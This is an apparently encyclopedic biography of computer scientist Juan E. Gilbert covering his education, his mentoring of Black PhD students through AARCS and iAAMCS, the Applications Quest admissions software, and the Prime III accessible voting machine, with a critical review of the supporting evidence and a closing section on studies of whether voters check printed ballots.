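# Juan E. Gilbert: education, academic career and honors

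## Education and first jobs, 1988 to 2000

Juan E. Gilbert is an American computer scientist at the University of Florida. He invented Prime III, an open-source voting system that voters can use by touch, voice or both, and Applications Quest, software that groups applicants by similarity so that a university can choose a diverse set of them. He has also spent much of his career mentoring Black doctoral students. The citation for his National Medal of Technology and Innovation, on the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Juan Gilbert* page, covers his election technology and his advocacy for diversity in computer science. His field is human-centered computing, the design and study of computer systems starting from the people who use them or are affected by them. According to Gilbert's website, he has been a Provost Fellow at Florida since 2026, after ten years as chair of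 its computer science department, and he still holds an endowed professorship there, a donor-funded post separate from the job of chair.

Gilbert grew up in Hamilton, Ohio, twenty minutes from Miami University in Oxford, where he earned his first degree. As a child he watched science fiction films and wanted to be like the heroes in lab coats, according to the University of Florida's *Empowerment Through Computing*. In an interview for the National Academy of Inventors' *Black History Month* (2022), he recalled his parents telling him that he could do anything if he worked at it. He loved chemistry in high school and began college majoring in it.

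Gilbert left chemistry to avoid graduate school. In the account he gave for Runestone Academy's *J Gilbert*, a chemist told him that chemists go on to graduate school after they graduate. Gilbert, the first in his family to go to college, replied that he had thought the whole point of a degree was to get a job. He had liked a programming course and knew that computing would get him work, so he changed his major. The EDU Ledger's *A Man of Many Parts* and the National Center for Women & Information Technology's *The Secret Sauce* also mention his wish to avoid graduate school. These accounts all rest on his own recollection, but they agree with one another and fit his degree, a Bachelor of Science in Applied Science with a major in systems analysis, the study of what an organization needs from its computers and how to supply it. Miami University's *Miami alumnus Juan Gilbert '91 appointed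 to National Science Board* (2024) confirms that he was in the class of 1991.

By graduation he was already working for NCR, a maker of cash registers, bank machines and business computers. In his CV, Gilbert (2025) dates the job, in Dayton, Ohio, from 1988 to 1995, so it overlapped with all or most of his time at Miami. The EDU Ledger places the job after graduation, so perhaps student work turned into a full-time post. NCR also gave him a minority scholarship in 1988 and a prize in a contest for innovative thinkers in 1990. His duties included installing PCs and printers, writing applications in C++ and administering the database behind a worldwide orders system. In the same years he had a campus job looking after a computer lab and a network and tutoring systems analysis majors. The tutoring is the earliest teaching on his CV.

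Corporate work did not satisfy Gilbert, and he started taking night classes in computer science at the University of Cincinnati. He earned a master's degree there in 1995 with a thesis titled "Road Map – An Intelligent Heuristic Application", under Raj Bhatnagar. One of his Cincinnati professors urged him to get a doctorate and said he would hire him if he did. "I'd never thought of it as an option," Gilbert told The EDU Ledger. However, in *(De)Programming Stereotypes* (Yates, 2005), a profile first published in 2002, Gilbert says that David Haddad, the dean of applied science at Miami when he was a student there, had earlier told him he would make a good professor.

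### Ohio State and Cincinnati

According to his CV, Gilbert was mostly in Columbus, Ohio, for the next two years. He held a Dean's Fellowship from The Ohio State University in 1995. From the summer of 1996 to the spring of 1997, he taught database programming, PC operating systems and program design part-time at Columbus State Community College. That spring he was also a teaching assistant at Ohio State in a C++ course for engineers.

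Gilbert's CV lists his doctorate as from Cincinnati in 2000, not from Ohio State, as these entries might suggest. *A Milestone Appointment at Clemson University* (2012), a notice in the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, lists Cincinnati for both his master's degree and his PhD.

Gilbert probably began doctoral study at Ohio State and finished it at Cincinnati. Black Enterprise's *Working Class*, from 2012, describes him three years into his doctoral studies and then skips "almost 14 years" to the present. This suggests that he was three years in by about 1998 and had started in about 1995, the year of his Ohio State fellowship. He received Cincinnati's Albert C. Yates Fellowship in 1997. He seems to have kept the same research subject when he moved. The first talk on his CV, given at Ohio State in June 1997, was about a web-based instruction system with interactive video, and his dissertation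 was also about web-based instruction.

The EDU Ledger reports that while Gilbert was a PhD candidate, his adviser failed to get tenure and Gilbert went back to corporate work for a while. If this happened at Ohio State, it would explain why he changed universities, but that is a guess, and his CV lists no company job between 1995 and 2000 that would match.

At Cincinnati he wrote his dissertation under Chia Y. Han. From 1998 to 2000 he was also a visiting instructor at Miami University, in the systems analysis department where he had been an undergraduate. During that time he gave a talk on the programming language Java for Miami's student computing chapter and one on JavaScript for a consortium of Cincinnati libraries.

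### Arthur, a tutor with several ways of explaining

The dissertation is titled "Arthur: An Intelligent Tutoring System with Adaptive Instruction". An intelligent tutoring system is teaching software that adapts its lessons to how each student performs. Gilbert and Han published five papers on the work in 1999, and one of them won a best paper award at WebNet 99, a web conference in Honolulu.

Arthur was based on the theory of learning styles, which holds that people differ in how they take in material (by seeing, by hearing, by doing) and learn better when the teaching suits them. In 1999, Gilbert and Han argued that it is very difficult for a classroom teacher to identify each student's style and impossible to accommodate them all at once. Software, however, can store many versions of a lesson and determine which one works as the student learns.

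*Learning Styles* (Gilbert and Swanier, 2008) gives the fullest description of Arthur in use. Gilbert wrote the article at Auburn University with Cheryl Swanier, using data collected through the system. The lessons covered pointers, a topic in C++ that beginners find hard. A pointer is a variable that holds the location of another piece of data in the computer's memory. Arthur divided the topic into five lessons: an introduction, pointers with constants and parameters, pointers and arrays, pointers and strings, and a second, harder lesson on strings. Each lesson had seven versions with the same content. Three versions (text, audio and pictures) explained the idea before giving examples, and three more used the same media but put the examples first. The seventh, called hands-on, also began with examples and added puzzles in which the student filled in the missing parts of a program.

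Arthur measured performance with a quiz at the end of each lesson. Students who scored at least 80% were considered to have mastered the lesson and moved on to the next. Those who scored lower had to repeat the lesson but could take a different version of it.

Suppose a student starts the introduction in the text version with explanations first. She reads that a pointer stores an address, and then sees a line of code that makes a pointer *p* hold the address of a variable *x*. She scores 60% on the quiz. Arthur keeps her on the introduction, and she switches to pictures with examples first. This time the code comes before any definition, next to a drawing that shows how *p* and *x* are related in memory. She scores 85% and moves on to constants and parameters. If she fails there, she can switch again. (The student and her scores are invented; the rules are Arthur's.)

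In this experiment, the students chose the next version themselves. The dissertation's title refers to adaptive instruction, and Gilbert also worked on having the software make the choice. His CV lists a 2000 workshop paper on using "case based reasoning" to select an instruction method. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding similar old ones and reusing what worked for them. In a tutor, that would mean finding earlier students with similar records and offering the version that had worked for those students.

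The experiment had 89 undergraduate volunteers, all taking a C++ course. They already knew loops, arrays and functions, and none had met pointers in any other language. On average they needed 2.47 attempts to pass the introduction, 1.72 for the second lesson and 1.25 for the third. For the fourth lesson the article's text gives 1.28 and its table 1.48. The fifth took 1.80. Students who had to repeat a lesson used 2.25 different versions on average. The average number of attempts also varied with the version:

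| Medium | Explanations first | Examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.86 | 1.42 |
| Audio | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Pictures | 2.78 | 1.46 |
| Hands-on | (no such version) | 2.86 |

Gilbert and Swanier concluded that learning styles fluctuate. If each student had a fixed style, a student who found it by passing the first lesson should have passed the others on the first attempt, but the averages for the later lessons stayed above one attempt. They also concluded that examples should generally come before explanations, the reverse of what they describe as usual practice in programming classes.

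The second conclusion is better supported. In each of the three media that came in both orders, students needed fewer attempts when the examples came first, and for text they needed half as many. But the gap for audio was small, and the hands-on version, which also put examples first, tied for the worst result. A bigger problem is that students picked their own versions, so the table mixes the effect of a version with the effect of who chose it and when. A student on a second attempt has already seen the material once. The introduction took the most attempts overall, so any version popular at the start would look bad for that reason alone.

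The claim about fluctuating styles is weaker, because harder lessons would produce the same pattern among students who had no particular style. Students also don't seem to have struggled much with the later lessons. If an attempt means taking the quiz once, an average of 1.25 attempts means that at least three quarters of the students passed the third lesson on the first try. That is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that students repeated every lesson at least once. The experiment shows only that Arthur worked as software for a real class, and that students who failed a quiz used the chance to hear the same material explained another way.

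### The only Black student in the room

Gilbert has often described his graduate years as lonely and said he always thought he was "the only one." He told the University of Florida that his classmates studied together in large cultural groups, while he was the only African American in the class and never saw anyone like himself in the field. Black Enterprise reports that three years into his doctoral studies, he knew no African American with a PhD in computer science.

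According to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Florida Professor Leads Effort to Aid Black Comp-Sci PhD Students*, Gilbert was close to finishing the Cincinnati program but on the verge of quitting when he met Andrea Lawrence, who chaired the computer science department at Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta. She introduced him to a community of other Black doctoral students in computer science, and he stayed. The EDU Ledger places the meeting at a conference, after his adviser was denied tenure and Gilbert had returned to corporate work. Both accounts describe meeting Lawrence as the turning point, but the first attributes his difficulties to isolation and the second to the loss of his adviser. He may well have faced both.

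Gilbert told Yates that another turning point was meeting the computer scientist Bryant York, who helped him develop his research interests and supported him in what he called a "sink or swim" atmosphere. In the summer of 1999 he spoke at the annual Conference for African-American Researchers in the Mathematical Sciences at the University of Michigan. In 2000 he contributed a chapter on African Americans in computer science to *Brothers of the Academy*, a book about young Black scholars.

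He received his doctorate the same year. University of Florida's *Juan Gilbert Honored with National Medal of Technology and Innovation* states that he was the first Black person to receive a PhD in computer science at the University of Cincinnati. The claim comes from his employer's press office more than twenty years later, not from Cincinnati. Gilbert has described being the only Black student in class there in the late 1990s, which is consistent with the claim but does not rule out an earlier Black graduate. He traces his later mentoring of Black doctoral students to those years, and told the University of Florida that the isolation made him want to "help bring other people along" as well as invent things.

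## Auburn and Clemson: faculty posts and the mentoring of Black doctoral students

Gilbert joined Auburn University in Alabama as an assistant professor in 2000. Yates reported a year and a half later that freshmen looked surprised to find a Black professor teaching their computer science class.

Auburn promoted Gilbert to associate professor in 2005 and to full professor in 2009. In between, he held a distinguished associate professorship from 2006 and a distinguished professorship from 2007, which the payment-processing company Total System Services (TSYS) funded with gifts of $100,000 each. His research group relied at first on small contracts. His CV lists $20,000 for a voice interface for police officers and $12,225 from a cattle auction company that wanted to sell online. Larger sums came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American academic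 computer science, mostly for drawing underrepresented groups into computing. Gilbert's old mentor Bryant York was lead investigator on the first such award, about $3.2 million over five years from 2000, and Auburn's share was $363,437. Gilbert also began his admissions software and his voting system at Auburn.

In August 2009 Gilbert moved to Clemson University in South Carolina as professor and first chair of its Human-Centered Computing Division. Clemson had just created the division to apply computing to practical problems and study how technology affects society, according to Who's on the Move's *Juan E. Gilbert to Lead Human-Centered Computing Division at Clemson* (2009). Esin Gulari, the dean of engineering and science, expected the division to work with engineers on campus as well as psychologists and sociologists. Gilbert said he had been doing this kind of work for years and that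 Clemson was giving it the recognition it deserved.

Gilbert led the graduate recruiting committee of Clemson's School of Computing from 2009 to 2014 and directed his division's graduate program from 2010 to 2012. From July 2011 to June 2012 he held a $20,000 professorship from the College of Engineering and Science. He left for the University of Florida in 2014.

### How he recruited and kept doctoral students

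Gilbert started by visiting historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs). A single visit could reach many possible applicants because about a quarter of Black students who earn a bachelor's degree in computer science do so at an HBCU, according to NSF data cited by Inside Higher Ed. He spoke at Tuskegee University in 2003 about going to graduate school for computer science. In 2009 and 2010 he gave a talk called "Why Should You Go to Graduate School?" at Albany State, Tuskegee and North Carolina A&T. Jessica Jones heard him speak as an undergraduate at Hampton University, chose Clemson, and finished her doctorate with him in 2018.

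In these talks he presented computing as a way to help people. He argued that women and minorities tend to choose professions that clearly benefit others, and that human-centered computing has this appeal because a student might, for example, work on a voting machine that people with disabilities can use. The evidence for this is rather old. In *Broadening Participation African Americans in the U.S. Computing Sciences Workforce*, a 2015 column, Gilbert, Jackson and colleagues cite studies of Black students' career preferences dating from 1971 to 1990, and ask whether the attitudes they describe still apply. Some students did choose Clemson for the subject matter, though, as did Shaundra Daily, who joined the faculty in 2011 and told Inside Higher Ed that the division's research was her main reason.

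Gilbert wanted undergraduates in the laboratory early, as freshmen if possible. When he arrived at Clemson, he said research was "a tremendous recruiting factor" because students had a real part in it and could start soon. An undergraduate who has worked on a project also has a better idea of what a doctorate involves.

Gilbert brought in doctoral students as a group so they would have the community he had lacked. By 2012, 12 of his 15 doctoral students at Clemson were Black, according to Black Enterprise, and seven more Black students had confirmed they would come to the university that fall. Jones told Inside Higher Ed that Gilbert's laboratory was "almost exactly like being at Hampton." The laboratory had a wall of pennants from its students' previous colleges, and Gilbert liked to show visitors around and brag about them.

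Money was a common obstacle. Wanda Moses contacted Gilbert about online classes and joined the doctoral program after he dealt with her worries about tuition and living expenses, The EDU Ledger reported. In 2011 he and two colleagues won $551,998 from NSF for scholarships in human-centered computing for underrepresented students and those short of money. Another student, Hanan Alnizami, had not seen graduate school as an option until Gilbert recruited her, much as he had once not seen a doctorate as an option for himself. She finished her doctorate in 2014.

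The last step was preparing students for academic jobs. From 2005 on, Gilbert gave talks and workshops on how to choose a doctoral mentor, look for a faculty post, start a research program and get tenure.

Kinnis Gosha earned a master's degree under Gilbert in April 2007, while Gilbert was at Auburn, and a doctorate under him in April 2013, while Gilbert was at Clemson. Gosha is now an endowed professor and department chair at Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college in Atlanta, where he can recruit undergraduates of his own.

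### AARCS and iAAMCS

At Auburn, Gilbert turned part of this method into a program, African-American Researchers in Computing Sciences (AARCS). The National Science Foundation funded it with $421,288 from March 2006, and Gilbert's CV lists a second grant of $215,952 from December 2008. Through AARCS, Black faculty members and graduate students gave talks at HBCUs across the Southeast. Advanced graduate students received online mentoring about academic careers through a Future Faculty Mentoring Program. Once a year, undergraduates and graduate students came to Auburn for a small conference on research and skills.

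A much larger successor followed in 2013, when NSF chose seven universities to run the Institute for African-American Mentoring in Computing Sciences (iAAMCS, pronounced "I am CS"), with Gilbert as lead investigator. The partners were Clemson, Alabama, Auburn, Carnegie Mellon, Rice, Wisconsin–Madison and Winston-Salem State, and the grant was worth about $5 million at its launch. The institute combined AARCS with three other NSF-funded alliances that had used different methods but all relied on mentoring. According to the NSF grant abstract, its main goal was to increase the number of African Americans earning doctorates in computing, so that more of them would become researchers in universities, government and industry.

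African Americans made up 1.3% of people receiving graduate degrees in computer science and 1.2% of tenure-track faculty, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *New Initiative Looks to Boost the Number of Blacks* (2013), but their share of undergraduates in the field was about the same as their share of the population. On these figures, the field lost Black students mainly after they had enrolled as undergraduates.

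In their 2015 column, Gilbert, Jackson and colleagues describe the institute's activities for school pupils and university students. Graduate students and undergraduates ran programming clubs and summer camps for middle and high school pupils. Second-semester freshmen and sophomores could do research during the academic year in areas such as robotics or game programming. Another program matched undergraduates with a mentor for ten weeks of research. A workshop covered writing applications for internships, graduate school and fellowships. Visiting lecturers spoke about research and faculty jobs and took questions. The institute also paid for students to attend the Tapia conference, a yearly meeting on diversity in computing, and supported a robotics contest there.

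Faculty advisers attended workshops that drew on research into what effective teachers of Black students do differently, and their students learned about managing time and reviewing literature. Later the institute wrote guidelines for departments on mentoring Black doctoral students, covering recruitment, community, research culture, advising, funding and professional development. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, planned to send them to more than 200 universities. Suzanne Ortega, president of the Council of Graduate Schools, told Diverse: Issues In Higher Education that the advice agreed with her organization's own research. She thought the hard part was getting more faculty to follow it, because universities seldom reward good mentoring. Until they do, she said, the work depends on committed individuals.

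### Six of 56

By 2012, Clemson had an unusually large share of the country's Black computer scientists. A CRA survey of 267 institutions found 56 Black tenured or tenure-track computer science professors, 1.4% of the total, and six of them worked at Clemson. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Clemson University Is a Mecca for Black Computer Scientists* names them: Gilbert, the associate professor Damon Woodard, and four assistant professors, Shaundra Daily, Christina Gardner, Kyla McMullen and Sekou Remy. Clemson's chief diversity officer, Leon Wiles, gave Gilbert most of the credit and said he had been "very aggressive" in recruiting.

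Inside Higher Ed reported that Clemson had 10% of the country's Black doctoral students in computer science, and Black Enterprise reported 9.3%, or 16 students, for 2010–2011. Gilbert told The EDU Ledger that his laboratory alone had about 7%. These figures are consistent. If 16 students were 9.3% of the national total, that total was about 172, and the 12 Black students in Gilbert's group were 7% of it.

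There were so few Black faculty nationally that one department could change the count substantially, and one hire added almost 2%. The other 266 institutions in the survey had 50 Black professors in total. But the cluster at Clemson does not by itself show that the country had more Black computer scientists. The four assistant professors had doctorates from MIT, Georgia Tech (two of them) and Michigan, and some or all of them might have found posts elsewhere. The evidence for an overall increase is stronger for students, because some of Gilbert's recruits, like Alnizami, had not planned on graduate school at all.

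An NSF grant abstract on Grantome, a database of federal research grants, makes the larger claim that from 2006 to 2009 Gilbert "mentored more than one-third" of the country's African American PhD graduates in computer science. His CV does not support this if "mentored" means supervised. He was major professor to four doctoral graduates in those years, and the CV marks only two of them, Dale-Marie Wilson and E. Vincent Cross, as minority students. Two would be more than a third only if the country had produced five or fewer Black computer science PhDs in those four years. At the 1.4% share of PhDs that Black Enterprise reports for 2011, five would correspond to about 360 computing doctorates in total over the four years, but American universities awarded well over a thousand a year. The abstract may also count students he helped through AARCS or advised informally, but it does not explain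 the figure.

Three more minority students finished their doctorates with Gilbert in 2010, and two in 2011. By October 2025 he had supervised 40 doctoral graduates. His CV lists 32 of them as minority, a wider category than Black. Ten of the 32 are now assistant, associate or endowed professors, and five others have university teaching jobs. Most of the rest work in industry or government, for employers such as Intel and the Department of Defense.

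It is harder to determine whether his programs had an effect beyond his own students. The best-known number for AARCS appears in the abstract of *Creating a Pipeline for African American Computing Science Faculty*, which cites a 2011 evaluation by LaVar Charleston and Jerlando Jackson. They found that the future-faculty mentoring program increased tenure-track hires by 11%. The abstract does not give the base for that percentage. If it was the national total of about 50, the increase was five or six people. Jackson was also an investigator on the AARCS grant, so this was not an outside evaluation.

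According to NSF's abstract for iAAMCS, the Center for Evaluating the Research Pipeline, a CRA unit, was to review the institute externally. The American Institutes for Research (AIR), a later research partner, studied how the mentoring works. AIR's *Collaborative Research* reports that social networks matter to students academically and personally, that different students use them differently, and that mentors who understand their students' cultures can help them with self-doubt. These findings are useful to mentors, but they don't establish how many more students finished because of the institute. A paper by Gilbert, Jackson and Jeremy Magruder Waisome on keeping Black doctoral students in computer science won a best paper award at a 2020 conference, according to the University of Florida's *Paper on Retaining Black Computer Science Students Co-Authored by CISE Chair* (2020).

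National counts of Black computer science PhDs and faculty rose, but much of the rise came too early for iAAMCS to have caused it. From 2003 to 2013, according to the 2015 column, the number of Black computer science PhDs grew by at least half, but their share stayed roughly flat because everyone else's numbers grew too. The number of Black tenure-track faculty more than doubled at every rank, but at their peak in that period they made up only 3.5% of assistant professors and 0.8% of full professors.

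Gilbert returned to the question with his colleagues Magruder-Waisome and Smarr in *An Analysis of Black Faculty in CS Research Departments* (2023). In December 2021, they searched the websites of 194 American departments with doctoral programs, looking through faculty photographs for people who appeared to be Black. Where a department had no photographs, they checked personal pages and LinkedIn. They found 106 Black tenure-track professors at 70 institutions, and none at the other 124. Judging race by appearance is a weakness, as they acknowledge, and some of the people they counted may not identify as Black. But in the departments that the CRA also surveys, they found 85, close to the CRA's count of 83.

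Those 83 were 1.7% of the faculty in the CRA's survey, up from 56 and 1.4% about a decade earlier. The same survey included 203 Black doctoral students, up from an implied 172 or so in 2010–2011, but they were only 1.4% of the total. Both numbers grew slowly, and most departments still had no Black professors.

The concentration had also shifted to Howard University and the University of Florida, which now led with five Black professors each. Clemson had dropped from six to at most two, since it was not among the eight departments with three or more. By then Gilbert had been at Florida for seven years, and some of his Clemson colleagues had gone with him. Auburn, which he had left in 2009, had three. Florida had also trained seven of the 106, more than any other university, followed by Georgia Tech and MIT with six each. Those seven probably include three of Gilbert's own graduates from his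 Florida years, who are now at Alabama, Clemson and the University of California, San Diego. The Clemson cluster seems to have depended heavily on Gilbert. This reflects well on him, but it is also a reason to doubt that a department can get the same result by adopting a set of guidelines.

### Mentoring awards

Gilbert's first major awards for this work came at Auburn. In 2005 the American Society for Engineering Education gave him its DuPont Minorities in Engineering Award. The later ones reward somewhat different things:

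| Year | Award | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Presidential Award for Excellence in Science, Mathematics, and Engineering Mentoring (PAESMEM) | Mentoring people from groups underrepresented in science and engineering |
| 2012 | Undergraduate Research Mentoring Award, National Center for Women & Information Technology | Bringing undergraduates into computing research |
| 2014 | Mentor Award, American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | Helping underrepresented students to doctorates in the sciences |
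| 2016 | Faculty Mentor of the Year, Southern Regional Education Board | Mentoring doctoral students who plan to become professors |
| 2018 | A. Nico Habermann Award, CRA | Increasing the numbers or success of underrepresented groups in computing research |
| 2022 | Doctoral Dissertation Advisor/Mentoring Award, University of Florida's college of engineering | Advising doctoral students |

Sources differ most on the date of Gilbert's presidential award. He received the 2011 award at a White House ceremony on 12 December, according to The EDU Ledger. Black Enterprise puts it in November, possibly the month of the announcement. The Tapia Conference's biography, *Dr. Juan Gilbert*, gives 2012, which looks like a mistake. The award came with $25,000 from NSF for more mentoring. Sources also differ on the date of his Richard A. Tapia award, which honors research together with work on diversity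 in computing. His CV lists 2013 and the conference lists 2014. He may have learned of it in one year and collected it in the next.

Auburn's Black graduate and professional students named a lecture series after Gilbert in 2013, four years after he had left. From 2017 to 2019 he served on a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on scientific questions. The committee's task was to establish what universities could learn from research about effective mentoring in science, technology, engineering, medicine and mathematics. Gilbert's own work on mentoring had drawn mostly on experience.

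### iAAMCS after Clemson

Gilbert took iAAMCS with him to Florida. His CV lists the original award at $6,285,735 by its end in September 2021, including $2,860,273 for Florida, and a further $500,000 for its last year. The next award, $1,762,414 starting in October 2022, had Gilbert's former student Gosha as its first-named investigator. Florida's share was only $94,190.

NSF later renewed its support for iAAMCS under Morehouse's leadership, as one of several alliances sharing $48 million. The National Science Foundation's *NSF investing $48M to broaden participation in computing* describes plans to raise graduate enrollment, support faculty at HBCUs, and collect data on students over many years. Those data might have provided the evidence of results that the earlier evaluations lacked.

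Florida's part of the new work lasted less than eight weeks. The University of Florida's list of Gilbert's grants includes an NSF award for an "IAAMCS National Network" that started on 3 March 2025 and ended on 25 April. The previous award continued to 30 September 2025. His CV, which he updated that October, gives the same end date for the previous award but omits the short one.

NSF probably terminated the grant. Between 18 and 25 April, the agency canceled more than 1,000 active grants, many of them related to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the American Institute of Physics. Sethuraman Panchanathan, NSF's director at the time, wrote in the agency's *Updates on Priorities* that projects whose impact was limited to subgroups based on protected characteristics did not serve its priorities. A network for African Americans in computing could easily fit that description. However,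 the university's list gives only the grant's dates and doesn't explain why it ended early, so the link to the cancellations is inferred from the timing.

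## Research on admissions, voting and bias in AI

Gilbert had been working on the legal limits of race-conscious programs since 2003, when the US Supreme Court decided two cases about admissions at the University of Michigan. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court voted 5–4 to uphold the law school's policy of considering race as part of a review of the whole application. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, it voted 6–3 to reject an undergraduate policy that gave applicants points for their race. A university could consider race but could not let it decide the outcome, and the Court did not explain how to do that. Gilbert recalled in Vice's *Behind the Color-Blind Diversity Algorithm for College Admissions* that both sides claimed victory, which convinced him that the problem was unsolved. He wrote Applications Quest in response.

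### Applications Quest

Michigan replaced its points system with one in which different counselors read and rated each application. Gilbert thought a university could not defend this kind of review in court. *An Investigation of Computational Holistic Evaluation of Admissions Applications* (Gilbert and Lewis, 2008) proposes a test in which two teams of admissions officers with the same training each fill 20 places from the same 200 qualified applications. If the teams might choose different people, the process is not reproducible, and the university cannot prove that race didn't decide who got in.

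Applications Quest compares every application with every other, which for 1,000 applicants means 499,500 comparisons. It puts grades, test scores and counselors' ratings of essays on a scale from 0 to 1 and squares the gap between the two applicants on each. For a category such as major, gender or race, it adds 0 if the two applicants match and 1 if they don't. The total measures how different the two applicants are.

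The software then sorts the applicants into as many groups as the university asks for. In one version, the two most different applicants each start a group, and everyone else joins the one they resemble more. The software splits the largest group the same way and repeats until it has enough groups. Finally, it recommends the most unusual member of each group, or several members if there are more places.

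Here is an invented example with six applicants and two places. All six meet the minimum requirements.

| Applicant | Grades (0 to 1) | Major | First in family at college | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | Biology | No | White |
| B | 0.7 | Biology | No | White |
| C | 0.8 | Biology | No | Black |
| D | 0.2 | Physics | Yes | White |
| E | 0.5 | Physics | Yes | White |
| F | 0.4 | Physics | Yes | White |

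C and D differ in all three categories, which adds 3, and by 0.6 in grades, which adds 0.36. Their total difference of 3.36 is the largest in the pool, so they start the two groups. A and B join C, while E and F join D. In the first group, C is the most unusual, differing by 1.04 from A and 1.01 from B, who differ from each other by 0.09. In the second group, D's grades are the furthest from the others'. The software recommends C and D.

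If the university leaves race out, the groups stay the same and D is still chosen, but A replaces C. Race decided one of the two places, although nobody gave it a weight or preferred one race to another. If A and B were Black and C were white, C would still be chosen. The formula also makes a mismatch in race count as much as the widest possible gap in grades. Real applications have many more fields, so each one matters less, but race can still decide a close choice.

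Gilbert and Lewis tried the software on a summer research program in science and engineering for minority students at a research university in the Southeast. The program had 50 places and was meant to keep its focus on minority students without excluding other applicants. In the first year it had 127 qualified applicants, of whom 85% were African or African American and 6.3% white. Gilbert calls the average difference between applications the difference index, which runs from 0% for identical applications to 100% for completely opposite ones. It was 57.0% for the whole pool and 62.3% for the 50 applicants the software recommended. The next year the program had 176 applicants, many more of them white, and the index was 29.1% for the pool and 39.23% for the recommended group. The two years are not comparable because the applications asked for different information.

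These gains are unsurprising because the software selects people to raise this index. A comparison with a human committee is more useful. *A Study of Admissions Software for Achieving Diversity* (Gilbert and Johnson, 2013) reports one from a research university in the South, where the software recommended a more diverse group than the committee had, at the same academic level and in a fraction of the time. Gilbert told Vice that he had made more than 30 such comparisons and that the software had produced a more diverse group in every one. He reported similar results from a University of Florida scholarship pilot in a conference session, *Applications Quest* (Gilbert, 2018). All of this evidence comes from the software's inventor. Clemson and Auburn were using the software by 2014, according to Vice, and Florida was using it to select scholarship students in 2022.

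Gilbert answered the objection that race remains an input by saying that the courts had forbidden racial preference but not the consideration of race. In The EDU Ledger's *Programming for Diversity*, he argued that grouping applicants by similarity lets a university include race without weighting it over other factors. He went further in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *A goal of diversity without litigation* (2008), saying, "You can actually prove that race is not the deciding factor." The software does treat all categories alike, which anyone can check by rerunning it. But race can still decide an individual case, as the example of the six applicants shows, and a rejected applicant such as A could prove it by running the software twice.

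In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Gilbert's distinction between using race and preferring it probably no longer protects a university. The university chooses which fields Applications Quest uses, so the software can run without race, but it may then recommend a less racially diverse group. Lee, Harvey and colleagues reached the conclusion stated in the title of their paper, *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*. Their finding fits Gilbert's long-held view that a university can admit a diverse class without lowering its quality. In 2014 he told Vice that the real problem was a shortage of places. He also predicted that if courts banned any use of race, rejected applicants would find something else to blame.

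### Prime III

Gilbert started working on voting machines after speakers at an engineering conference in the early 2000s told him and his students that there was no way to vote safely by machine. Punch cards had failed in Florida's 2000 election. His group had a first prototype of Prime III in 2003, according to Undark's *A Scientist’s Quest for an Accessible, Unhackable Voting Machine* (2022).

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 required every polling place to have at least one machine for people with disabilities. Gilbert wanted a single machine that everyone could use. A shared machine avoids two problems that arise when only a few disabled voters use a special one: poll workers get little practice with it, and its ballots may be easy to trace to the people who cast them.

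A voter using the touchscreen chooses a candidate in each contest. Pictures help people who have trouble reading. The machine prints a paper ballot, and the voter feeds it into a scanner to be counted. A blind voter can put on a headset, listen to the candidates' names and say "vote" after the right one. Bystanders hear only that word, so the choice stays private. Voters can also combine touch and voice, or use paddles if both are difficult.

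Tests with voters changed the design. A trial at the Alabama Institute for the Deaf and Blind was so noisy that Gilbert had to improve how the system picked out a voter's voice. He added the pictures before a test with people of varying literacy. His later work includes a 2015 study of how much background noise the speech system can tolerate and a 2017 focus group of blind voters in Alachua County, where the University of Florida is.

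The National Science Foundation gave $93,056 for research on Prime III in 2007. In 2011, the US Election Assistance Commission awarded $4.5 million over three years for accessible voting technology. Gilbert was lead investigator, and Clemson's share was $1,188,467.

New Hampshire piloted Prime III and was using it by 2018. Gilbert and Louis (2025) write in *A Stateless Transparent Voting Machine* that the state certified Prime III for statewide use as its accessible voting system. Butler County, Ohio, where Gilbert grew up, adopted it in 2018 and uses it for accessible remote voting. Eric Corbin, the county's deputy director of elections, told Undark that he calls or texts Gilbert when the code needs a small change and usually hears back within a day. Voters in Wisconsin and Oregon have also used Prime III.

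Gilbert testified to Congress in 2008 and 2020 and served on the National Academies committee on the future of voting. He received an accessibility award from the Federal Communications Commission in 2012 and, in 2021, the Social Impact Award of SIGCHI, the main professional society for research on how people use computers. He was also president of a company, Applications Quest LLC, from 2007 to 2016. From 2009 to 2012 he advised Everyone Counts, an online-voting firm that had paid for some of his research in 2008. In 2021 Election Systems & Software, one of the three companies that dominate the US market for voting machines, gave him $10,000 for research.

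### Do voters check the paper?

Voters make their choices on Prime III, a ballot-marking device, and it prints a paper ballot to be counted. Officials can recount the paper ballots by hand, which is supposed to protect against hacking. But if malicious software prints the wrong name, a recount will confirm the wrong result. Only the voter knows which choices should be on the ballot, so the system is safe only if voters read their printed ballots.

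Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether voters notice when a machine changes their choices on a printed ballot. They ran the study at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2020 as *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* They had asked ES&S for equipment for six months without success, so they bought older machines on eBay and modified them. In 2019 they set up mock polling places in two Ann Arbor libraries and recruited 241 people to try "a new type of voting machine." The ballot had 13 real contests from the 2018 midterm election. The machine changed one of the voter's choices on every printout.

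Without any prompting, 40% of voters looked at the printout for at least two seconds, 7.8% identified the error in an exit survey, and 6.6% told a poll worker. The Michigan team also tried several ways of getting more people to check:

| What voters saw or heard | Voters | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 91 | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 6.7% |
| A reminder at check-in | 30 | 6.7% |
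| After printing: the paper is the official record | 25 | 16.0% |
| After printing: have you reviewed each selection? | 31 | 12.9% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the "official record" reminder | 13 | 38.5% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the "reviewed" question | 21 | 85.7% |

The last result is impressive, but it comes from only 21 people, and most real voters don't bring a written list. Part of the problem is that people misunderstand the printout. In the Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots*, fewer than half of the participants realized that the printout was the vote to be counted, and many thought the machine or "the cloud" already had their vote.

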